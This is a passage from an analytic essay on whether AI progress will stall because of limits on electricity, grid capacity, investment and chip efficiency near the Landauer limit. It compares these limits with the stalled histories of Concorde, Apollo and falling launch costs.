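The burden is much heavier in a few places. In the United States, Ostrovsky puts AI's share of electricity consumption at a few percent, well below air conditioning's 12%. If present trends continue, American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the 120 gigawatts that all American industry averaged in 2025. Smaller countries could not host anything similar. According to Epoch AI (2025), 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the American grid and 2.5% of China's, but 90% of Britain's.

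### Electricity's share of the cost

Electricity is a fairly small part of what an AI data centre costs. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion to build, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. Suppose that the hardware lasts five years and everything else fifteen:

- Hardware costs $30 billion / 5 = $6 billion a year.
- Buildings, cooling and other equipment cost $14 billion / 15 ≈ $0.9 billion a year.
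- With cooling, the site draws about 1.4 gigawatts, or 12 terawatt-hours in a year at full load. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1.2 billion.

Electricity then makes up about 15% of the cost of computing, and less once interest and staff are included. If the price of electricity doubled, computing would cost only about 15% more. A company that can afford the chips can therefore outbid most other users for power.

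Electricity for larger AI data centres is affordable at present prices, and would be even at much higher ones. This weakens the premise that adding cores makes the energy prohibitively expensive. Getting the electricity to the site on time is harder than paying for it.

### Waiting for the grid

A company can build a large data centre in one to five years, about as long as it takes to build a wind or solar farm. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), which cites the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections worldwide in early 2026, according to WAM's *IEA* (2026), a news agency's summary of another IEA report. The queue includes power plants and batteries as well as data centres. The IEA thought better use of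 existing lines and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects fairly soon.

Equipment is scarce too. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the IEA's analysis of AI and energy, lists waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers are wary of building factories for a boom that might not last.

Some developers have stopped waiting and generate their own power, usually from natural gas. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, which used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, then spiked in nearby parts of Memphis.

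On-site power is hard to scale up. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in load, and the IEA calculates that developers have to build 30–70% more capacity than the site uses. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be supplying data centres by 2030.

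The grid could supply more data centres if they used less power at peak times. Grids have to meet demand on the few hottest or coldest days of the year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, if American data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the existing grid could serve another 76 gigawatts of data centres. But owners of expensive chips dislike switching them off, and the technical problems are considerable.

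Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. If trends continue, training a leading model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first.

These obstacles cause delays but set no fixed limit, and they have not yet prevented very fast growth. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026. It should reach about 50 gigawatts when the sites are complete.

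### How long power can keep doubling

A simple calculation shows why growth at this pace must end. Suppose that the computing power of the largest training run grows fourfold a year while chips do 1.4 times as much work per joule. The power it needs then grows by a factor of 4/1.4 ≈ 2.9 a year. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so a run that draws 1 gigawatt today would need all of it in

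ln 3,500 / ln 2.9 ≈ 8 years.

The fourfold figure is too high for this purpose, because some of the growth in training compute came from longer runs, which use more energy but not more power. Data on the largest sites avoid this problem. Their computing capacity doubles every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, and their power every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity per watt therefore rises about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the improvement in chips. World electricity output is now slightly higher. If 485 terawatt-hours is 1.5% of it, the average is about 3,700 gigawatts. At that rate of growth in power, a site starting at New Carlisle's 1.04 gigawatts would reach this average after just under twelve doublings, or about ten years.

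The limit for AI as a whole is closer, because AI runs on many sites. Epoch AI put the power capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that capacity doubled every year, it would equal the world's entire electricity output at the end of 2032. World supply is expected to grow by 3.5% a year, which would postpone that date by only about four months.

Nobody will give all the world's electricity to AI, so AI's power use has to stop doubling before it reaches that level. If the doubling continued, AI would use a tenth of world output, about 370 gigawatts, in 2029. The IEA's projection of a tripling in five years implies an even earlier slowdown, because that is growth of only 25% a year.

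Present levels, however, are well below any such limit. Even if AI were limited to a tenth of the world's electricity, its power supply could grow 12-fold, from 30 gigawatts to 370. If chips kept improving at their present rate in the meantime, AI's computing power would grow about 40-fold. A single 10-gigawatt training run would use roughly a hundred times the power of the largest known one. The sceptics are right that the trend can't last until 2040, let alone 2100, but they can't infer from this how capable AI will be when it ends.

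### Paying for it

Money may run short as soon as electricity does. The four largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, raised their capital spending from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600–700 billion for 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) finds that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world spends on oil and gas production.

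By May 2026 total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. The IEA expected the largest technology companies to increase their spending by 75% in 2026. If total AI spending grew at that rate every year, it would reach a tenth of world output in a little over four years. Epoch AI thinks that any acceleration from here would require "dramatic economic changes".

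The IEA forecasts another $4 trillion of data-centre-related investment by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Spread over four or five years, that is $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, so annual spending would roughly level off.

Companies can pay for larger data centres if their revenue grows. Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year and its revenue about tenfold, on Ostrovsky's figures, but no company can sustain such rapid revenue growth for long. Until revenue catches up with spending, the industry depends on investors. The IEA warned in April that data centres had become too expensive for technology companies to fund from their own balance sheets. The pace of construction would therefore depend partly on investors' confidence.

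That mood worsened in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell. Asianet Newsable reports that one fund invested in companies that build AI infrastructure had fallen by more than 43% since January. A fund for AI and power infrastructure had lost only 2%, and a data-centre fund had gained over 9%.

A fall in share prices makes new capital more expensive, though it does not stop work on sites that companies have already paid for. A long slump could slow the growth of computing well before limits on the grid do.

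### If compute growth slows

Several forecasters expect slower growth in computing. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027, when training runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. If past trends continue, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. The paper describes the chips and the money as attainable and power as the likely main constraint.

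These forecasts cover computing, not what AI will be able to do. They still give a rough guide to AI progress, because multiplying training compute by the same factor has tended to bring similar improvements. The table shows how long a tenfold increase in training compute would take at different growth rates.

| Scenario | Growth in training compute per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
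| Trend since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.4-fold | 2.6 years |
| Power grows as the IEA projects for AI sites | 1.7-fold | 4.1 years |
| Power stops growing and only chips improve | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years |

(The last two rows assume that run lengths and the share of AI's power devoted to training stay the same, and that chips go on improving by 40% a year.)

Progress from larger training runs would take about three times as long under the IEA's projection as it has since 2020, and nearly five times as long if power stopped growing. Overall AI progress would slow less, because better methods also improve models. However, developers need computing power for the experiments that produce those methods.

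A slowdown on this scale from the pace of the early 2020s would support the weak version of the stagnation argument. It would not be enough to support the strong version, because growth of 1.4-fold a year is still a doubling about every two years, without any increase in electricity. Chips could sustain that rate until 2100 only if physical limits allowed it.

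## How far chips are from physical limits

If chips kept doing 40% more work per joule every year until 2100, they would be about 65 billion times as efficient as they are now. Physics rules this out for any computer that works the way present ones do. The disagreement is about how long before 2100 the improvement has to stop, and what AI could do by then.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let that disorder vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum for one bit is

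E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule can therefore pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Nvidia's Rubin, running at 2,300 watts, does 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second. Each one takes

2,300 / (3.5 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules,

or 66 femtojoules, which is 23 million times the Landauer limit. Annual gains of 40% would close that gap in about 50 years. Computers have already come further than this. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, an operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s, roughly 10¹⁵ times as much as on Rubin.

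### Why the real gap is smaller

The figure of 23 million compares a whole arithmetic operation with erasing a single bit. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note for the organisation Forethought, assumes 10 bits to allow for intermediate steps.

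Real circuits discard information at almost every gate. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a very economical 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch during an operation. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all chips today.) Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle.

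Transistors also have to switch reliably. Heat makes electrons jitter, and the chance that the jitter flips a bit is about e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the chance is 50% and the bit is useless. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock rate of 1.83 GHz. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, they switch about 5 × 10²⁶ times a year. Keeping errors down to one a year takes a barrier of

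ln(5 × 10²⁶) × kT ≈ 61 kT,

almost 90 times the Landauer limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a similar practical floor of about 100 kT per switch, though it notes that neural networks tolerate some errors and could run below it.

Moving data through wires takes more energy than computing with it. On present chips, according to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, sending one bit across the chip takes 600, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Smaller transistors bring the parts of a circuit closer together, but the capacitance of each centimetre of wire has not fallen since at least 2007.

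The gap looks even larger when measured per token instead of per switch. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that AI hardware uses 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic minimum energy per token, while its logic gates use only 10³ to 10⁶ times the Landauer limit per switch. The rest of the gap arises because a model does about 10¹² operations per token, a number that better transistors can't reduce.

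### How much improvement is left

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the best efficiency that CMOS chips could ever reach. They added up two costs, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

They left out leakage after calculating that it would be small in most cases. For each quantity, they chose a range of values that an ideal chip might achieve.

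| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance of the wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each for the transistors and the wires. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges repeatedly and looked at the distribution of results. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They concluded that efficiency gains had an even chance of ending after another 207-fold improvement on the H100.

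The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold. The input ranges are matters of judgement, and the central estimate assumes that engineers will do better than the industry's roadmap. The roadmap projects 0.6 volts, wires near the long end of the range and no cut in capacitance by 2037. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the wires alone would limit chips to about 16 times Rubin's efficiency.

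Rubin has hardly reduced the room for improvement in energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues found. The remaining room is 130- to 170-fold for 16-bit numbers and 240- to 310-fold for 4-bit numbers. It is larger for 4-bit numbers because Ho and colleagues assumed that halving the length of a number cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, and real chips have saved less.

Davidson and colleagues adopt the 200-fold figure for present technology, so their note does not confirm it independently. They add that hardware approaching the Landauer limit could gain about six orders of magnitude in all. Rubin's 4-bit operations already use less energy than the 100-femtojoule floor given in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*.

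The next table compares these limits with Rubin's 4-bit efficiency at 2,300 watts. The second row leaves out wires and combines the smallest number of switches with the 100 kT floor.

| Limit | Operations per joule | Gain over Rubin | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 310-fold | 17 |
| 30 switches at 100 kT each | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 5,300-fold | 25 |
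| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2 million-fold | 43 |
| Landauer limit, 1 erasure per operation | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 23 million-fold | 50 |

At the present pace, chips would reach all of these limits before 2080. The sceptics are therefore right that the efficiency of conventional chips cannot keep growing exponentially until 2100. That growth may well stop in the 2040s.

By then, however, AI could have about 3,700 times today's computing power if it used a tenth of the world's electricity, about 12 times its present share, and chips reached the central estimate. Davidson and colleagues think the number of chips can grow more than their efficiency can. They calculate that AI's share of electricity could grow to 100 times its early 2025 level, and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses. Together these would allow a 300,000-fold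 increase.

### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a hundredth of what one Rubin chip draws. People on both sides of the argument cite this figure, but what it implies depends on how much computing the brain does, and estimates of that differ by a factor of 100 million.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He thought matching the brain could plausibly take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second, and that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. *More than MACs* (2025) counts each signal through a synapse, a connection between neurons, as one operation.

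Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, arrive at 10²⁰ to 10²¹. They start from about 10¹⁵ signals a second and multiply by 1,000, because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one neuron. They then multiply by 100, because a neuron also computes when it does not fire.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule | Efficiency (Rubin = 1) |
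|---|---|---|---|
| *More than MACs* | 7 × 10¹³ – 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹² – 3.5 × 10¹³ | 0.2–2 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10¹³ – 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ – 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.03–330 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 3 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ – 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁸ – 5 × 10¹⁹ | 330,000–3.3 million |

The highest estimate, 10²¹ operations a second, is hard to accept as a count of what neurons physically do. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows the brain's 20 watts to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or only seven per operation. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near that limit. He notes that some cells use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. A computer might still need 10²¹ operations a second to imitate neurons in detail, but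 it may not have to imitate them to think as well as a person.

People who expect a singularity argue that machines as efficient as the brain must be possible, because evolution built a general intelligence that runs on 20 watts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's efficiency about six orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit. This suggests that much more efficient machines are possible too, although the paper notes that operations and bit erasures are not strictly comparable.

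Jacob Cannell draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on LessWrong. He argues that a synapse multiplies by moving charged particles, and that the number of particles limits the precision of the result. He estimates that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes roughly 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. After including the energy used by the brain's wiring, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what any machine of its kind and size could achieve. If so, AI will reach human level only when chips are close to their limits, and will have little room left for a sudden leap.

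*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that Cannell's limits come from engineering, not thermodynamics. A digital circuit could in theory multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, and agreed to word this more carefully.

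With that qualification, Cannell's figure holds up quite well. The central estimate of Ho and colleagues, converted to 8 bits by their own rule, is about 5,300 electronvolts per operation. They used a completely different method, but the uncertainty is fivefold, so the close match is partly luck.

But Cannell, who has argued in most detail that the brain is efficient, was arguing against an AI that improves itself enormously within hours or days. In the same discussion he says he expects smoother progress that leads to a singularity in about 2048. He therefore treats the brain's efficiency as a reason to expect a slower approach to a singularity.

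### Hippke's argument from energy

Michael Hippke uses the Landauer limit to argue for the strong conclusion. His LessWrong post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* makes two main assumptions:

1. Computers cannot get around the Landauer limit, so a euro's worth of energy will never buy more than about 10²² FLOP.
2. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. Getting an answer in half the time takes more than twice the energy, extra copies of an AI do not speed up most tasks in proportion, and algorithms eventually stop improving.

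He gives the first a probability of 90% and the second about 80%. In his example, an AI with an intelligence of 200 points runs on 1 kilowatt, and a few more points might take ten times the power. He concludes that exponential growth in capabilities would probably break down before a singularity.

Several commenters accepted that growth must end somewhere but asked why it would end so early. One said that if AI outclassed people at everything as thoroughly as the program AlphaZero does at chess, that would be a singularity, even if improvement stopped ten doublings past human level. Another pointed out that a gorilla has 56% as many cortical neurons as a person, yet a person is far more than twice as useful to the economy. A defender of Hippke's view answered that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than a human can exist, which is a fair point but unrelated to energy.

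One commenter gave less than a 1% chance that 10²² FLOP per euro is a fundamental limit, but it is a reasonable limit for conventional chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 36 million joules, so that price implies about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. This is almost exactly Ho and colleagues' central estimate for 16-bit numbers. The Landauer limit would allow about 100,000 times as many FLOP per joule.

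Even at Hippke's price, energy for a machine doing Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would cost less than a tenth of a cent an hour. At the 10²⁰ to 10²¹ of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, it would cost €36 to €360 an hour. Hippke's argument can therefore rule out affordable human-level AI only if AI needs about as much computing as the highest estimates for the brain. Diminishing returns, his second assumption, may still slow progress beyond human level, but he gives no figures for how quickly returns diminish.

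### A 2023 forecast of running costs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast something more specific, the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps and got 0.4%. The least likely step, at 16%, was that running such an AI would cost less than $25 an hour.

They assumed that an H100 would do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for $2.50 an hour. Matching their estimate of the brain's computing power would take 100,000 to a million H100s, at $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so costs had to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected better hardware to cut costs by a factor of 10 to 100. The rest of the reduction had to come from AI that needed much less computing than a brain. They divided the possible computing requirements, from under a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computing power to over 100,000 times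 as much as a brain's, into ten ranges and gave each a 10% chance.

Prices have since fallen much faster than hardware alone would allow. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023 by one estimate and 13-fold a year by another, both cited in Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). At these rates, a 100,000-fold fall would take about four and a half to seven years. Computing per dollar rises only about 1.5-fold a year, so most of the fall comes from better software, more efficient serving and price competition.

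These prices are for a fixed benchmark score, which is not equivalent to an hour of human work. The computing that models use is more direct evidence. At 10¹² operations per token, a model writing 100 tokens a second does 10¹⁴ operations a second, a millionth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower estimate for the brain. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements that include a mathematical proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Such projects can use many copies of a model at once, and present AI still falls short of doing nearly all human work. But the computing needed for much skilled work seems to fall in or near the lowest of the ten bands.

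A probability of 16% for this step therefore looks too low now. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that if AI matched the cost of a human by 2043, it would almost certainly be because it needed far less computing than a brain, not because of radically better transistors.

### Alternatives to present chips

The limit that Ho and colleagues calculated applies to digital chips that erase bits, send signals as electric charge and keep memory separate from arithmetic. Several designs lack one of these features.

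A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it need not erase anything. It also recovers the energy of the charge on its wires instead of losing it as heat. In principle, it could use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit. But the charge has to move slowly, and halving the energy loss roughly doubles the time each operation takes. Doing the same work in the same time then requires more chips, which already cost far more than the electricity they use. Cannell describes the field as little more than one researcher, Mike Frank, and some graduate students.

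Optical links are much closer to wide use. Sending a bit off a chip now takes 1,000 to 10,000 femtojoules. Light saves energy over long distances because it does not have to charge a wire along its whole length. But optical parts have to be about as large as the wavelength of light, which makes them 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a sceptical essay on the future of chips, notes that start-ups that set out to build optical computers have turned to making links between ordinary ones.

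The stacked memory beside every leading AI accelerator is a three-dimensional design already in mass production. Each added layer costs more and lies farther from the processor. The next step would be to put small arithmetic circuits inside the memory itself. This could save a lot of energy, because fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips that serve many users at a time would save less, because they already share each fetch among those users. Stacking the arithmetic circuits themselves is harder, because the inner layers can't easily shed their heat.

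Analog chips could multiply with a few transistors instead of thousands, but small changes in temperature or manufacturing distort their signals. Most companies that tried them have failed or gone back to digital logic. Superconducting circuits lose almost no energy in their wires but need extreme cooling and larger parts.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave less than a 1% chance that anything would replace the transistor at scale by 2043. They quote chip researchers who say that a new device usually takes about 20 years to go from first demonstration to factory production. This lead time is a strong argument against a replacement by 2043, but a much weaker one against a replacement by 2100, because three such cycles could fit before then.

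The essay on semiconductors predicts that chip progress will end in perhaps 30 years and that an alternative is unlikely to take over. Computing could still get cheaper after that, because manufacturers everywhere would catch up with the best designs within about ten years and owners could use the same chips for decades.

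## Supersonic airliners and Moon landings: abilities gained and lost

Chips could improve for decades before reaching physical limits, but a technology can stop well short of its limits. Sceptics often point to aerospace, where some abilities have disappeared. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 50 km/h. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at nearly 40,000 km/h, 800 times as fast, a doubling about every seven years. At that rate people would now be travelling at about 1% of the speed of light. Instead, the Moon landings ended in 1972, the supersonic airliner Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011. The speed record for a jet aircraft, about 3,530 km/h, dates from 1976.

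In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) uses his family's history to argue that technological progress has slowed. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. He writes of his own lifetime, "I saw men walk on the moon, with little to come of it". In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) notes that only eight years separated the first human spaceflight from the first Moon landing. He adds that cars, telephones and radio spread just as explosively, but "most of these fields then slowed down dramatically". He accuses believers in a singularity of treating machine intelligence as the one exception.

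Neither writer says much about why flight stalled. The reason matters, because computing may not face the same physical limits, laws or lack of customers.

### Concorde

An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to balance its drag, and drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, where the aircraft begins to create shock waves. The lift-to-drag ratio measures how much weight an aircraft can hold up for each unit of drag. Roughly,

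fuel per passenger-kilometre ∝ weight per passenger / (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency).

Concorde weighed about 1.9 tonnes per passenger at take-off, compared with 0.9 for an early Boeing 747. Its lift-to-drag ratio at cruising speed was about 7, and the 747's was about 17. Concorde's engines were better, turning some 40% of the fuel's energy into useful work instead of 30%. The ratio of fuel use is therefore about

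(1.9/0.9) × (17/7) × (30/40) ≈ 3.8.

In published comparisons, Concorde used about three to five times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747, depending on the 747's model and number of seats.

Concorde passengers crossed the Atlantic in just under three and a half hours instead of about seven, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). In 1997 a return ticket between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. Choosing Concorde over the cheapest seat therefore cost about $1,100 for each hour saved. British Airways and Air France found enough passengers willing to pay this to keep 14 aircraft in service, but no other airline bought the plane.

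American law further reduced the market. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land after people complained about the noise in surveys (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). But Pan Am and TWA had already given up their options to buy Concorde that January. They could see a ban coming, but high operating costs alone were enough to justify the decision.

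In the summer of 2026, the FAA proposed lifting the ban on supersonic flight over land for aircraft whose boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). Concorde's boom measured about 1.9 pounds per square foot. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) says the agency aims to finish this rule, and another on take-off and landing noise, by mid-2027.

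One way to meet the limit relies on sound travelling faster in the warm air near the ground (about 340 metres a second) than in the cold air at cruising height (about 295). This difference bends the boom upwards, and if the aircraft flies slowly enough, the boom never reaches the ground. In still air, the highest speed at which this works is about 340/295 = 1.15 times the local speed of sound (Mach 1.15), only about a third faster than an ordinary airliner. Rowe (2026) notes in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* that NASA is also testing an aircraft that makes a quiet "sonic thump" instead of a boom.

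The company closest to replacing Concorde is Boom Supersonic, whose planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60–80 people at Mach 1.7 for about the price of a business-class ticket. Boom first ran the core of its engine on 21 November 2026. It will use the core first in gas turbines for AI data centres and hopes turbine sales will help pay for the airliner, but the turbines' launch customer cancelled a $1.25 billion order in September. Boom aims to start carrying passengers in 2029. UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* reports that United's chief executive, whose airline has a conditional agreement to buy Overture, thinks it will take longer. In March he put the chance of Overture ever entering service at 50–50.

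### Apollo and the Shuttle

Rockets face a harsher physical limit than airliners. The rocket equation gives the mass of a fully fuelled rocket relative to its mass when empty:

full mass / empty mass = e^(speed gained / exhaust speed).

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen and oxygen, the best fuel in common use, give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. The ratio of the rocket's fueled mass to its empty mass must then be e^2.1, or about 8, so seven eighths of the fueled mass is propellant. Doubling the required speed squares the ratio, to about 65. *Why did growth slow after 1973?* points out that chemical fuels have barely improved since the 1960s. NASA tested a nuclear rocket engine with nearly twice the exhaust speed, but the government cancelled it in 1973.

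The Moon landings ended because the government stopped paying for them. The rocket equation makes landings expensive, but that was equally true in 1969, when NASA managed two. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966, with more than half of it going to Apollo, and fell to about 1% by 1975. It is now under 0.4%. At the 1966 share, NASA would get about $300 billion a year today, roughly twelve times its actual budget. The main purpose of the landings was to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. After the first one there was much less reason to keep going, and NASA cancelled the last three planned missions.

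The Shuttle was supposed to make spaceflight cheap. Experts in the early 1970s expected launches to cost $400–600 per kilogram by the 1980s (in 2018 dollars), according to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021). The table shows how launch costs changed. The Saturn V and Titan figures come from *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021), and the Shuttle figure is a NASA estimate quoted in SlashGear's *How Much Does It Cost To Go To Space?* The last two are SpaceX's own figures, reported in Forrester's *SpaceX forecasts plummeting launch costs* (2026).

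| Rocket | Cost per kilogram with a full load |
|---|---|
| Saturn V, 1969 | $6,300 |
| Space Shuttle, to the space station | $93,400 |
| Titan 4B, 2002 | $18,400 |
| Falcon 9 | $2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy | $1,400 |

(These are dollars of different years. The Saturn V figure covers only the rocket, while the Shuttle's includes a share of the whole programme's costs, so the real gap between them was smaller.)

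A Shuttle flight carrying 16 tonnes of cargo to the space station cost about $1.5 billion. NASA had to refurbish the spacecraft extensively after each flight, and the Shuttle used most of its lifting power on its own weight. Two accidents killed 14 astronauts. After the last flight in 2011, the United States could not launch people into orbit until SpaceX did so in 2020.

For about forty years after Apollo, the sceptics' description of rocketry was largely right. Governments had given up a rocket that was cheap for its size, and most of its replacements were worse value.

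### Launch costs and the return to the Moon

Launch costs have since fallen well below the Apollo level. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected data on 4,405 launches. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $20,000 in the early 1970s, stayed there until the early 1990s, and reached $3,868 in 2025. On average, the cost has halved about every 14 years since 1960, compared with every 1.7 years recently for AI chips.

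Most of the savings on launches in the last three decades came from customers moving to cheaper rockets. Any one rocket family became only about 6% cheaper each time the total payload it had carried doubled. This fits Kurzweil's idea of one technology taking over from another, except that the cheaper rockets took about twenty years to arrive.

Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040. If they are right, launches will reach the price experts had expected for the 1980s half a century late, in about 2036.

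The claim that launch capacity is lower than in 1969 no longer holds. The four Saturn Vs launched that year could together have put about 430 tonnes into orbit. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* reports a world total of about 4,900 tonnes for 2025, with SpaceX accounting for roughly 80%.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown more than 700 times but reuses only its lower stage. Its successor, Starship, is meant to be fully reusable. On 14 November 2026 the launch tower in Texas caught Starship's upper stage on its return from orbit for the first time, as Ya Libnan's *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026) reports. The booster was lost, and the heat shield still needs work between flights. Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry* reports that SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion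 developing Starship, nearly 40 times the roughly $400 million it spent on Falcon 9. Full reuse could be worth that, but the jump in cost fits the sceptics' view that each advance takes far more resources than the last.

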